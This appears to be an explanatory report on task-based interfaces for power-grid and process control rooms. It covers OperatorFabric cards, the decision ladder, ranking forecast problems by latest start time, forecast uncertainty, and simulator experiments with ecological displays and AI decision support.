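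The card then shows the two actions with their simulated effects. The operator can choose one or propose another, and can also label the card with an objective, such as keeping the line below 96%. With the new forecast, starting the generator would bring the line down to 92%, and switching would bring it to 96%, which just misses the objective. The operator chooses the generator at 16:25, five minutes before that option expires.

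The card now holds a procedure that lists whom to call, how much power the generator should produce and when. The operator confirms it, and the software can send the commands to the equipment when they are due. At 17:15 another forecast puts the load at 101% without the generator. The operator goes back one step and halves the generator's planned output, without having to diagnose the problem again. At 18:00 the line is at 95%, and the operator closes the card.

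Other operators can see the same card throughout. If the shift changes at 17:00, the new operator can read what the previous one decided and why. A colleague responsible for a neighbouring area can see that the generator is starting.

### The decision ladder

The order of these steps comes from the decision ladder, a model by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen of how operators get from noticing a problem to acting on it. On the way up the ladder, the operator notices a first signal, gathers information and makes a diagnosis. At the top, the operator predicts consequences, compares options and chooses a goal. On the way down, the operator defines the task, plans a procedure and carries it out.

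The higher a response is on the ladder, the more thought it needs. Responses at the bottom are automatic, and operators have practised them many times. In the middle, operators recognise a situation and follow a rule or checklist. At the top, they reason from their knowledge of the system because no ready answer fits.

A beginner may go through every step, but an expert can skip some. An operator who has seen several busbar faults, for example, might go straight from the diagnosis to the procedure. This saves time if the fault is the usual one, but causes trouble if it is a different fault that looks similar.

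Marot and colleagues adapt the ladder to forecasts. Either a forecast or a real-time alert can start the process, and experts have more shortcuts. The adapted ladder also has a review step, because a decision made at 16:25 for six o'clock leaves time for new information to arrive. In the original ladder, an operator who found that something had gone wrong would start again from the bottom.

| Step on the ladder | What happens on the card |
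|---|---|
| First signal | The forecast creates the card |
| Gather information and diagnose | The card shows the load, the forecast, the maintenance work and a probable cause |
| Predict consequences and compare options | The card shows the simulated effect of each action |
| Choose a goal | The operator sets the objective and selects an action |
| Define the task and plan the procedure | The card lists the calls, settings and times |
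| Carry it out | The operator confirms, and the software sends the commands |
| Review (added) | A new forecast sends the operator back to an earlier step |

The hope is that software will do more of the work of gathering information and carrying out actions, so that operators can spend most of their time at the top of the ladder, diagnosing problems and weighing risks. This is plausible, but the ladder describes how people make decisions, which doesn't prove that a screen arranged in the same order will help them. A card that shows every step might slow down an expert who normally skips three of them.

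The ladder also follows one problem at a time. Marot and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are closely connected, since controlling voltage affects the monitoring of equipment and generators. They also acknowledge that the ladder has no way to set priorities. They say hypervision would overcome both limits "in theory" by combining results from all the applications.

### How the cards reach the operator

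Hypervision would keep SCADA, the forecasting programs and the market system running in the background. They would exchange data through standard connections, so a company could replace one application without rebuilding the others. The new platform could first run beside the existing control system, then take over its functions step by step.

Both papers give OperatorFabric, an open-source program, as an example of the interface. According to OperatorFabric's documentation, an application publishes a card as a small data file that lists the sender, the card's process (such as a maintenance job), the stage the process has reached, the start time and the severity. The four severities are alarm (red), action (orange), compliant (green) and information (blue). Because "alarm" is a severity level here, a red card is not necessarily an alarm in the usual sense.

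The program sends each card to the people who need it. A card addressed to both the northern control centre and the dispatchers reaches only people who belong to both groups and have permission to see that kind of card at that stage. A card can also have a "last time to decide". A clock on the card shows the minutes left as that time approaches, and once it passes, the operator can no longer respond.

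Operators see the cards in a feed, ordered by severity and by the period they apply to, and can click one to open its details alongside. A timeline across the top shows when events are due, and an agenda gives an overview of a chosen period. Applications can update a card by sending a new version, which replaces the old one. In one example from the documentation, the card for a critical situation is red at first, changes as the situation develops and turns green when the situation ends. OperatorFabric also archives all the cards that people and applications have exchanged.

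OperatorFabric delivers and displays cards, but other software has to determine their content. If every application published one card per alarm, the busbar fault would produce 41 cards, and the operator would be no better off. An experimental setting can stack cards with the same tags, but the applications have to tag them consistently, and the stack still contains separate cards.

By September 2023, RTE had been using OperatorFabric in its operations for two years, according to LF Energy (2023), the Linux Foundation's group for open-source energy software. LF Energy presented it mainly as a tool for managing crises. LF Energy's *OperatorFabric Annual Review 2025* (2025) reported that a growing number of RTE projects use it. In a demonstration LF Energy describes, a user attached a computer model of the grid to a card and triggered a task for another organisation. Exchanging structured messages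 like this is useful, but a much smaller change than replacing the alarm list.

Other projects have worked on the assistant itself. IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025) describes InteractiveAI, a platform the French research institute developed with RTE, the railway company SNCF, the telecoms company Orange and the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation. InteractiveAI became the basis for AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power, rail and air traffic networks. That project led to AINETUS, a set of open-source tools for grid operators that connects to OperatorFabric. AINETUS is still at LF Energy's earliest project stage. Slides from AI4REALNET (2026) show InteractiveAI as its interface.

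No control room has yet combined these parts. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) includes hypervision in its design, but notes that TenneT's GridOptions, which suggests remedial actions, still runs as a separate tool. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis written at TenneT, calls hypervision a vision "not yet grounded in existing work practices or tools".

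### Two-way interaction

A ranked list could leave operators simply carrying out the software's instructions. To prevent this, Marot and colleagues want operators to be able to create, edit and reorder tasks. An operator who hears by phone that a storm has damaged a pylon could add a task before any sensor reports a problem. Operators could also pause one task to deal with another, then return to the first.

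The assistant could also ask the operator for information it lacks. Suppose the data show a line as available, but an operator has just rejected two actions that would use it. The assistant could ask whether the line is out of service and until when, then stop suggesting actions that use it until then. Marot and colleagues stress that the assistant should remember such answers, because people dislike repeating a request.

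The reasoning draws partly on the failures of earlier assistants. The researcher Lucy Suchman criticised the expert systems of the 1980s for treating plans as instructions to follow exactly, when people use them as a guide and adapt them to circumstances. Microsoft's Clippy, an animated paper clip that offered help with documents, annoyed users by interrupting at the wrong moment. The RTE researchers therefore want the assistant to take into account how busy the operator is, interrupt less often in tense situations and be easy to dismiss. Judging how busy someone is would be difficult, and they expect to rely heavily on feedback from operators.

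Uncertain forecasts are another reason for the operator and the assistant to talk. If the wind forecast for one valley keeps changing, the operator could tell the assistant to use the steadier regional forecast, and the assistant could switch back to the local one as the forecast time approaches. When the assistant is unsure, it should also give the reason, such as missing data, because the operator may be able to find out more.

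The InteractiveAI project took a more cautious approach, described in *Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering* (Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues, 2026). Its assistant recommends actions only when the operator asks for them. The operator can then compare the recommendations, apply one or propose another solution. This avoids unwanted advice, but an operator who is too busy to ask might miss useful help. The project defined twelve scenarios, including anticipating events and handling several at once, but the paper covers work on only one, managing a single event.

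In all these designs, the operator remains responsible for the grid. Marot and colleagues define an assistant as software that makes tasks more efficient while developing the operator's skills, which sets it apart from automation meant to work alone. For the same reason, they want operators to keep practising how to solve problems by hand.

### The busbar fault on one card

The assistant could present the fault that produced 41 alarms as a single card. The table shows what the operator would read and how many alarms each entry covers.

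| Entry | Alarms behind it |
|---|---|
| Busbar dead after a fault; all six breakers open | 17 |
| Two neighbouring lines above their limits | 2 |
| Two nearby substations with low voltage | 2 |
| Five more overloads possible if another line fails | 5 |
| Two generators unable to deliver full output | 2 |
| Left out: repeats of one line's alarm | 7 |
| Left out: breaker inspections, sent to the maintenance department | 6 |

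Grouping alarms by cause would give the operator much the same facts, but the card would add information that was not in the alarms. It could show that a fifth line at the substation is out for maintenance, that a crew is working there, and that the line could be back in service in 40 minutes. It could also list possible actions and their expected effects on the lines and substations.

A card this short leaves out the order of the alarms, which some operators at Halden wanted to see. It also loses the hint from the seven repeats that one line was hovering around its limit. The entry "all six breakers open" doesn't show the evidence for it, which matters if one of the messages is wrong. A link from each entry to its original alarms would solve part of the problem, provided the operator has a reason to click on it.

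### What the papers leave open

Somebody has to decide which signals belong to the same task. The busbar card combines a repair that may take days with overloads that may need action within 20 minutes. Splitting it into two cards would give each its own deadline and let two operators share the work, but would make their connection harder to see. A forecast update might also move an overload by half an hour or to the neighbouring line, and the software would have to determine whether this is still the same task. Marot and colleagues leave a fuller list of task types to future work, and neither paper gives a rule for merging or splitting tasks.

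Tasks can also affect each other, so recommendations that are right for each problem alone may conflict. For example, one card might recommend lowering a generator's output to relieve a line, while another recommends raising it to support the voltage nearby. The 2020 paper describes forecast problems in two areas and raises the question of whether acting in one would make the other less secure, but it explicitly doesn't offer a solution.

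Software could test the possible actions together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With six open cards and four choices on each, including doing nothing, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. RTE's forecasts for the day use five-minute steps, so testing every combination over the next three hours would take about 147,000 simulations of the grid, even without considering the failure of any line. Many of these are unnecessary, because distant parts of a grid may hardly affect each other. But the software would first have to determine which tasks it can safely treat as separate, and that can change whenever an operator switches a line.

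The hardest case is a problem that nobody has prepared for. Each kind of card in OperatorFabric needs a template that determines how its details appear. Without one, the operator sees little more than a title and a short summary, even if the card contains more data. Marot and colleagues would let operators write a card from scratch in unusual situations, which works only if an operator notices the problem first. They also want the software to detect unusual situations, but don't explain how.

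As a precaution, the software could put every signal it can't assign to a task on a separate list. That list might be short on an ordinary day, but during an unfamiliar fault it could contain most of the alarms. The operator would then be back to reading them one by one, perhaps with less practice than before.

Marot and colleagues suggest starting with routine, time-consuming tasks of little value, so that operators can get to know the assistant where mistakes matter less. This is sensible, and such tasks are the easiest to write templates for. But an assistant that handles them well may still help little in an alarm flood.

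## How should tasks be ranked when the problems are only forecast?

An alarm list usually puts the newest or most severe alarm at the top. That works reasonably well if every alarm describes a current problem and every response takes effect at once, but responses to forecast problems take time. A small overload forecast for noon may need action at nine if the only remedy is a generator that takes three hours to start, while a large overload forecast for ten can wait until about 9:45 if switching a line will fix it. Sorting by severity or by when the problems are due would put the large overload first, even though the small one needs action sooner. OperatorFabric's feed has this weakness because it orders cards by severity and period, although each card can include a last time to decide.

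### Latest start time

It is better to rank tasks by their latest start time, which is the time of the expected problem minus the action's lead time and the time needed to decide. Lead time is how long an action takes to have its effect. The generator in the six o'clock example has a lead time of 90 minutes, so if the operator needs five minutes to decide, the latest start time is 16:25.

A task becomes hopeless only when it is too late to start any of its actions, but the operator may lose the cheapest one much earlier. The time of the problem is also uncertain. If the overload could come as early as 17:40, a cautious operator would start by 16:05.

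Latest start times show which task will run out of time first, but they don't always give the best order of work. Suppose that at 7:00 one task takes 15 minutes and is due by 7:20, while another takes two minutes and is due by 7:10. Their latest start times are 7:05 and 7:08. An operator who does the longer task first finishes it at 7:15 and misses the other deadline, but one who does the shorter task first meets both. When several tasks compete for one person's time, ordering them by deadline is safer.

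### Two areas, one operator

Marot and colleagues describe an example grid with two areas. At 7:00, forecasts show a possible overload in area 1 around 9:00, with three corrective actions available. They also show a possible overload in area 2 around 8:30, with a single preventive action that the operator has only a couple of minutes to start or reject. The table adds invented actions and times to this example.

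| Area and problem | Action | Lead time | Time to decide | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2, 8:30 | Shift output between two power stations | 80 minutes | 5 minutes | 7:05 |
| Area 1, 9:00 | Start a slow generator | 90 minutes | 5 minutes | 7:25 |
| Area 1, 9:00 | Discharge a battery | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 8:25 |
| Area 1, 9:00 | Pay a wind farm to reduce output | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 8:45 |

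Area 2 comes first because its only action expires in five minutes. It would come first even if the forecast overload in area 1 were much larger. Area 1 can wait for the 8:00 forecast because the battery and the wind farm will still be available then, although waiting means giving up the slow generator. In Marot and colleagues' example, the 8:00 forecast no longer shows a problem in area 1, so waiting would have avoided an unnecessary action, but the operator can't know this at 7:00.

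### Act now or wait

No better forecast for area 2 will arrive before 7:05, so the operator has to decide with the present one. As with checking an alarm, the operator should act if the probability of the problem times the loss it would cause is greater than the cost of acting. Suppose the overload has a 60% probability and would cost €50,000, and the action costs €20,000. The expected loss is €30,000, so the operator should act. The break-even probability is the cost of acting divided by the loss, here 40%. The rule assumes that the action always works. If it worked only half the time, it would save €15,000 on average, which is less than it costs.

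Suppose the overload in area 1 has a probability of 25% and would cost €100,000. Starting the slow generator costs €10,000, and using the battery later costs €15,000. Under the simple rule, the operator would start the generator, because the expected loss of €25,000 is greater than €10,000. But the rule leaves out the option of waiting for a better forecast.

Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, extend the rule to include that option. Let q be the chance that the next forecast will justify acting, r the chance that the problem will occur even though that forecast didn't justify acting, C the cost of acting later and L the loss. The expected cost of waiting is:

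q × C + (1 − q) × r × L

Of 200 mornings like this one, 50 would have an overload due. The 8:00 forecast would predict an overload on 50 mornings and be right on 47 of them. It would predict no overload on the other 150 and be wrong on three. So q is 25% and r is 2%.

| Policy for area 1 | Average cost per morning |
|---|---|
| Never act | €25,000 |
| Always start the slow generator | €10,000 |
| Wait until 8:00, then use the battery if needed | €5,250 |

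Acting later costs 50% more, but waiting still saves €4,750 on average because on some mornings the operator no longer has to act.

Jewson and colleagues tested their rule on temperature forecasts for 2,760 summer days in Stockholm, made 108 and 36 hours ahead. They compared it with always deciding on the first forecast, always waiting for the second, and applying the simple rule each time. Their rule did best overall, although the simple rule sometimes beat it when acting late was expensive. The later forecasts were only about 10% more accurate, so even a modest improvement can make waiting worthwhile. Grid operators would wait hours instead of days, and would need to know how much their own forecasts improve in that time.

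### What can change the order

The ranking depends on probabilities that may be wrong. Suppose past records show that when the forecast for area 2 gave a 60% chance of an overload, one followed only 30% of the time. The expected loss is then €15,000, which is less than the cost of acting, so the operator should leave area 2 alone.

The same overconfidence that would remove area 2 from the list can make area 1 urgent. If the 8:00 forecast wrongly gives the all-clear on 15 of the 150 mornings instead of three, waiting costs €11,250 on average. Starting the slow generator for €10,000 is then the better choice, and the operator has to begin by 7:25.

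An assistant could detect this by comparing its past forecasts with what happened. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) proposes checking whether the costs that users of a weather forecast should expect match the costs they actually incur. A forecast with a small average error can still fail this check near the limit, where users make their decisions.

The action in area 2 might also make area 1 worse. Suppose it doubles the chance of an overload there to 50%, and the 8:00 forecast now predicts an overload on 100 of the 200 mornings and wrongly predicts none on six. Waiting in area 1 would then cost €10,500, slightly more than starting the slow generator, so the operator would need to act there before 8:00. Acting in area 2 would still be worthwhile, because its €10,000 advantage exceeds the €4,750 it adds to costs in area 1. If it added more than €10,000, it would be better not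 to act in area 2. A list that scores each task separately would miss both the need to act earlier in area 1 and the extra cost of acting in area 2.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

ISO New England, the grid operator for the north-eastern United States, explains in *Wind Forecast MAE and Bias* that wind forecasts generally have larger errors the further ahead they look. Errors are smaller for a fleet of wind farms spread over a large area than for a single farm, because some of the errors cancel out.

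New Zealand's Electricity Authority required most wind and solar farms to use a central forecasting service from August 2025. Average errors in short-term wind forecasts were about 4% to 9% lower from August to December than a year earlier, according to the Authority's *How accurate wind and solar forecasts and the new forecasting arrangement are crucial*. But some wind farms' errors increased, and on 17 December wind output was more than 100 megawatts below the forecast, which contributed to a jump in prices.

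Under the earlier arrangement, forecasts for the last two hours assumed that output would stay the same. The Electricity Authority notes that this produced large errors when the wind was rising or falling quickly. An operator would most need a good forecast at those times, so a small average error can be misleading.

NESO (2026), the British system operator, reported a demand forecasting error of 985 megawatts for March 2026, a few per cent of national demand. Solar forecasts can be off by more. On 30 July 2026, the Texas grid operator's *Forecast Variability Report* (ERCOT, 2026) estimated that solar output could fall short by over 3,000 megawatts during the peak hours two days later. In Alberta, the average day-ahead error for wind and solar together was 6.0% in October 2024 (AESO, *Day Ahead Wind & Solar Power Forecast vs. Actual Wind & Solar*, 2024).

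These figures are hard to compare, partly because the industry has no common way to measure forecast errors. An international standard is still in preparation, according to *Forecasting for the Weather Driven Energy System* (Draxl, Giebel and Möhrlen, 2025), the report of an international forecasting group.

A task about congestion needs a forecast for one line, but it is hard to find published figures on how accurately companies predict the loading of individual lines a few hours ahead. Forecast errors that cancel out across a country may not cancel out around one substation. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) warns that equipment could be at risk when forecasts miss local changes, such as where many homes have installed solar panels. A line's safe limit can also vary, because wind and cold air cool the line and let it carry more. In *Probabilistic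 Dynamic Line Rating with Line Graph Convolutional LSTM*, Kim, Dvorkin and Kim (2025) argue that a single forecast value often misrepresents this limit. Their method, which forecasts a range, reduced operating costs on a simulated Texas grid.

Small forecast errors matter most near the limit. Suppose a line's forecast loading is 102% and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The chance of an overload is about 69%, and at a forecast of 98% it is still about 31%. A program that shows only "overload" or "no overload" would treat these as opposite cases, although an operator with a break-even probability of 20% should act in both.

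### Showing the uncertainty

Forecasters often show uncertainty as a band around a line on a chart. A 50% band, for example, should contain the true value half the time. People tend to act when the band crosses the limit, so its width can set the operator's threshold for acting even if nobody intended it to. When the upper edge of a 50% band reaches the limit, the chance of exceeding the limit is 25%, but with a 95% band it is only 2.5%.

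Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, studied a related decision with 923 members of the public. Participants played a grid operator who could switch off a circuit to prevent a wildfire if the wind might exceed 50 miles per hour. They earned a bonus for correct choices, paid a small cost for switching off and lost more if they left the circuit on in dangerous wind. These payoffs made switching off worthwhile when the chance of dangerous wind was above 35%. The study used 50% bands, which earlier work had found best for this task, while 95% bands made people more cautious.

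Participants in the experiments also saw the forecaster's confidence in the forecast, such as "low" or "high". Seeing it changed their decisions, and several visual versions had effects similar to the text. Showing confidence could help when a forecaster doubts a model for reasons the band doesn't reflect. But the participants weren't operators, and they had no other tasks to deal with.

A narrow forecast range can also make people overconfident. *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty* (Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which 120 people decided how much of an offshore wind farm's output to sell when high wind might shut it down. They saw a single forecast first and then a range. The range improved some decisions more than others, and in one case where it showed little uncertainty, participants wrongly took the risk.

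Operators may find probabilities hard to use under time pressure, and *Predictions and Decision Making for Resilient Intelligent Sustainable Energy Systems* (2024) recommends training and suitable displays. ERCOT's report uses the words low, medium and high but also gives the megawatts for each, so readers know what "high" means. *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?* (Messori, Jewson and Scher, 2022) argues that forecasters should also show how much the next forecast might change.

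A task card could combine these ideas in a few words. For area 2 it might read, "60% chance of overload; worth acting above 40%; start by 7:05; no new forecast before then." For area 1 it would give the time of the next forecast and the actions that will no longer be available by then. The operator could open the chart with one click. Such a card may require new software because, according to Möhrlen and colleagues, grid companies' energy management systems can't work with ranges of possible outcomes.

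### False forecasts make false tasks

Base rates affect forecast tasks just as they affect alarms. Suppose software checks 1,000 possible overloads each morning and five are real. If it catches four of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 995, the operator gets about 24 tasks, 20 of them false. At five minutes each, the false tasks take 100 minutes, and some may rank above a real one.

A false task can do more harm than a false alarm because it includes an action for the operator to take. An operator who discharges a battery for an overload that never comes may not have it available for a real one an hour later. Mistakes are also hard to detect after preventive action, because if no overload follows, the action may have worked or the forecast may have been wrong. Simulating the same period without the action would help to tell which. Without this check, software that learns from past decisions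 would count many false tasks as successes.

Tasks can also chatter. If the software creates a task whenever the chance of an overload exceeds 40%, and successive forecasts give 41%, 38% and 42%, the task appears, disappears and returns. A dead band would help too, for example by keeping the task until the chance falls below 30%. Raising the threshold would remove more false tasks but delay some real ones past their latest start time. It makes sense to set the threshold lower for problems whose only remedy is slow than for problems the operator can fix in minutes.

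### Rules, optimisation and learning

The simplest ranking sorts tasks by deadline and removes those not worth acting on. An operator can check it by hand and see why a task moved. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) describes a refinement called the expected cost of delayed action, which is the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action available later. In the example, delaying until 8:00 without a new forecast would cost €10,000 in area 2, where the only action expires, and €5,000 in area 1, where the battery replaces the generator. This measure puts area 2 first and gives the size of the gap, but it still treats each task separately.

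Optimisation searches for the best combination of actions across all the tasks. It can account for an action in one area that harms another, but the number of combinations grows very quickly, as it does when testing all the open cards together. Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022), in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, studied part of the northern Dutch grid with seven adjustable substations. Changing one substation gave about 200 possible layouts, changing two gave 15,000, and changing three gave 600,000. At one second per simulation, checking all 600,000 would take about a week.

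Uncertain forecasts add work because each layout has to perform well in several possible futures. *Day-Ahead Transmission Grid Topology Optimization Considering Renewable Energy Sources' Uncertainty* (2025) gives each wind scenario a probability. On one test day, the day-ahead forecast greatly overestimated offshore wind in the early and late hours, so a plan based on that forecast alone would have assumed the wrong conditions.

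Viebahn and colleagues also compared a simple rule, which always chose the single change that helped most at that moment, with a program that had learned by trial and error in a simulator. On a simulated sunny day, the rule reduced the overloads but didn't remove them all. The learned program removed them by changing two or three substations, because it could take a step that helped only later. A ranked list could fail in the same way as the rule if it always recommended the best action for the top task.

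A program can also learn when to act on a forecast and when to wait for a better one. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) tested this in a simulated problem where forecasts improved over time but options expired. The program's average score was 16% higher when it received the updated forecast. The main result uses a forecast accuracy chosen after several were tried, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

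Operators can't easily check a choice made by a machine-learning program. Viebahn and colleagues reported in 2022 that even the best programs in a series of grid-control competitions failed in over 30% of test scenarios. Newer programs may do much better, but an operator would still need to know when not to trust them. A sensible compromise would be to calculate deadlines with a fixed rule that operators can check, and use optimisation or learning to suggest actions and warn of conflicts between tasks.

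There is little control-room evidence for any of these rankings. The clearest case comes from NASA's Mission Control in Houston, where engineers monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013), a paper from the 1990s that later went online, describes Vista-II, which entered service there in 1993. The system ranked possible faults by likelihood and possible actions by expected value, accounting for how quickly delay would make things worse. An earlier prototype had also ranked faults by the harm expected from delay.

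Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but they give no measurements of whether engineers made faster or better decisions. Vista-II ranked explanations and responses for one spacecraft's engines, which is easier than ranking unrelated problems across a national grid. TenneT's GridOptions doesn't rank an operator's tasks. No published trial appears to have compared ways of ranking forecast tasks in a working grid control room, either with each other or with the order that experienced operators would choose.

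## What do experiments in plant and nuclear control rooms show?

Researchers have tested several parts of the task-based idea separately in simulated chemical plants and nuclear control rooms. They have tried displays that group related information, on-screen procedures, and AI advice that arrives before the alarm. Most helped, but some helped only with certain kinds of fault, and some improved one measure but worsened another.

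### A redesigned display at an ethylene site

The largest gains were in a 2004 trial at NOVA Chemicals' site in Joffre, Alberta, which has three ethylene plants. Operators at the two older plants used a traditional display with one window on each screen. The newest plant, which opened in 2000, had a display based on research by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, the industry group behind the Sasol trials. *Supporting Key Console Operator Interactions through the Control System Interface* (Errington, DeMaere and Wade, 2005) describes the display and the trial.

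The newer display has eight screens. The top four always show an overview of everything the operator is responsible for, including the alarm list and graphs of the main measurements. The screens below show a whole process unit alongside a close-up of part of it. Selecting a valve or sensor immediately opens its details and a graph of its recent history, which takes several awkward steps on most displays. Bright colours are reserved for abnormal conditions, and a right click brings up the engineers' notes on an alarm. The designers took some of these ideas from old wall panels, where paper charts sat next to the controls and each alarm lamp was near the part of the plant it belonged to.

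This display gathers related information, as a task card does, but operators still have to decide which problem to handle first and what to do about it.

*ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (Errington, Chemical Processing, 2006) reports a trial with 21 professional operators, all volunteers. Ten used the traditional display and 11 used the newer one, each on the training simulator for their own plant. Plant experts chose faults from past incidents at the site and matched them between the two simulators.

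| Measure | Traditional display | Newer display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to deal with a fault | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Faults dealt with successfully | 70% | 95.5% |
| Faults noticed before the first alarm | 10% | 47.7% |

Each operator worked through nine scenarios, but the published times cover only four. The percentages of faults solved are also consistent with four scenarios, which would mean that operators solved 28 of 40 faults with the traditional display and 42 of 44 with the newer one. The difference in time is large, at about one and a half times the typical spread between operators. Chance alone would produce a difference this big about 0.3% of the time. Errington and colleagues report a figure below 0.1%, which doesn't match their test statistic, but the result is strong with either figure.

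The display may not have caused the whole difference. The researchers could not assign operators to displays at random, because each group worked at its own plant. They tested the operators' knowledge and recorded their experience, and Errington describes the groups as equally skilled. But the newer plant's operators had trained extensively on simulators before it opened, and the plant may be easier to control. The two displays also differed in too many ways for the trial to show which feature mattered most.

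The consortium and NOVA paid for the trial, and Errington's consultancy works on this kind of display. An independent repeat with random assignment would help show how much of the 41% time saving is due to the display. The industry still relies heavily on the original figures, which PTQ (2025), a refining trade magazine, reprinted two decades later.

### Displays for faults that nobody foresaw

A display built around known tasks may be little help with an unknown fault. Ecological interface design, a method that Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed, is meant to avoid this by showing how the physical process works. Suppose 500 kilograms of water enter a heat exchanger every second and 480 leave it. Both flows may be within their limits, so no alarm sounds, but a display that compares them shows the operator that water is going missing, even if no engineer ever considered that leak. The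 operators at Milford Haven had no display that compared flows in this way.

*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) tested ecological displays at Halden with six licensed crews. The simulator copied the crews' own plant, a Swedish boiling-water reactor. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the researchers analysed only the six operators who ran it. Each operator used three kinds of display: computer versions of the plant's original wall panels, an improved version with small graphs, and the ecological displays. The alarm displays were the same throughout.

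Plant procedures covered the faults in only half of the scenarios. As in the alarm experiment at Halden, an expert scored the operators' actions, with separate scores for the first five to ten minutes, before any alarm, and for the 30 to 40 minutes that followed.

The type of display made no significant difference when scores were averaged over all the scenarios. The ecological displays had a clear advantage only before the first alarm, and only for faults that the procedures didn't cover. This pattern accounted for 12% of the variation in scores after the researchers adjusted for workload. Such a pattern would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Each operator met each combination of display and fault type only once, so each average is based on six observations.

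The researchers had also expected the ecological displays to help with unforeseen faults after the alarm, but found no such benefit. They suggest that by then the operators were mostly carrying out decisions, using controls that worked the same way on every display. That explanation is plausible, but it would limit the displays' practical value to the minutes before an alarm, when an operator who notices a leak may be able to prevent the alarm flood. A Canadian government research council and the Halden project paid for the study.

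The effect on situation awareness is less clear. Kwok (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, used three measures with the same six crews and found that awareness was about as good with the ecological displays as with traditional ones. In another analysis, the team found an advantage, but again only for faults outside the procedures. Kwok expected more training to help. The crews had about seven hours with the new displays, compared with years on traditional ones.

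*Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007) provides the most direct test of task information. In a petrochemical simulator, professional operators used either their current displays or one of two ecological displays. One ecological display showed only the physical workings of the process, and the other added information about the operators' tasks. Both groups with ecological displays finished faster and made fewer control actions than the group with current displays. Those who also had task information diagnosed faults better and earned higher performance scores.

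That result supports showing task information alongside a picture of the process, but Jamieson did not test task information alone, so it doesn't support replacing the picture with a list of tasks. Lau and colleagues came to a similar view at Halden and recommended testing ecological displays with added support for procedures.

*Integrated System Design*, a paper on related design methods, lists six sets of process-control experiments that favour ecological displays, including those by Jamieson and Lau. *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision* reports that Anokhin and colleagues found that operators made fewer errors, reacted faster and were under less load with an ecological display for a nuclear plant. Many of the earlier experiments took place in laboratories. The evidence is also less independent than the number of papers implies, because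 Jamieson worked on both the petrochemical and the Halden studies.

### Procedures on screen

A task card would include a procedure, which many plants still keep on paper. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared paper and on-screen procedures in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. The 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Polytechnic University of Turin. The researchers divided them into four equal groups. One group had paper procedures and uncoloured alarms. The other three had alarms coloured by priority. Of these, one had paper procedures, one had on-screen procedures, and one had on-screen procedures plus advice from an AI system.

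Every participant dealt with the same three faults in the same order, and after each one rated how helpful the procedures had been. These are the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 for the groups with coloured alarms:

| Procedures | First fault | Second fault | Third fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| On paper | 4.33 | 4.57 | 3.48 |
| On screen | 4.23 | 4.15 | 3.32 |
| On screen, with AI advice | 4.26 | 3.98 | 3.10 |

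No difference between paper and screen was significant, nor was any difference between the two groups with on-screen procedures. Paper came closest to a significant lead on the second fault, where its rating was also significantly higher than the AI group's. The paper booklet was easy to search because it had a table of contents and a yellow tab for each section of the plant. A screen may have a bigger advantage at a plant with shelves full of procedures.

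These ratings are weak evidence about performance, because a participant can like a procedure and still carry it out wrongly. Amazu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Xu and others in which the format of emergency procedures did affect how many errors people made.

Help with finding the right procedure may matter more than where the procedure appears. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on software that identifies which procedure to use for an abnormal event at a nuclear plant. The 32 participants were graduate students with backgrounds like those of new operators, and all had to pass a test first. With the software, they made 25% fewer errors, decided 25% faster and reported less mental workload. The gain fits the task-based idea well, since a card would open the relevant procedure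 automatically, but the gain depends on the software recognising the event correctly.

### AI advice that arrives before the alarm

Abbas and colleagues also tested the AI system in the formaldehyde plant. They compared people who had only on-screen procedures with people who also had a suggestion box. The plant, faults and groups match those in the study by Amazu and colleagues, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same experiment. The European Union paid for the project.

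The system first estimates the probability of each possible fault from the plant's readings. It does this with an influence diagram, a network of causes, effects and possible actions that experts build in advance. Each action gets a score for how well it would work under each fault. The system multiplies each score by the fault's probability, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total:

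expected value of an action = sum of (score if the fault is present × probability of the fault)

Suppose the pressure in the methanol tank is falling. There is an 80% chance that the automatic pressure control has failed and a 20% chance that the nitrogen supply has. Adjusting the nitrogen valve by hand scores 90 in the first case and 10 in the second, while switching to the backup supply scores 40 and 95. The totals are 74 for the valve (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10) and 51 for the backup, so the system recommends the valve. If new readings raised the chance of a supply failure to 60%, the totals would be 42 and 73, and the system would recommend the backup.

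A second program, trained by trial and error in a simulator, then suggests an exact valve setting. The influence diagram gives only a range, and if the exact setting falls outside that range, the operator sees the range instead. This is a useful safeguard because the range comes from expert knowledge that people can inspect.

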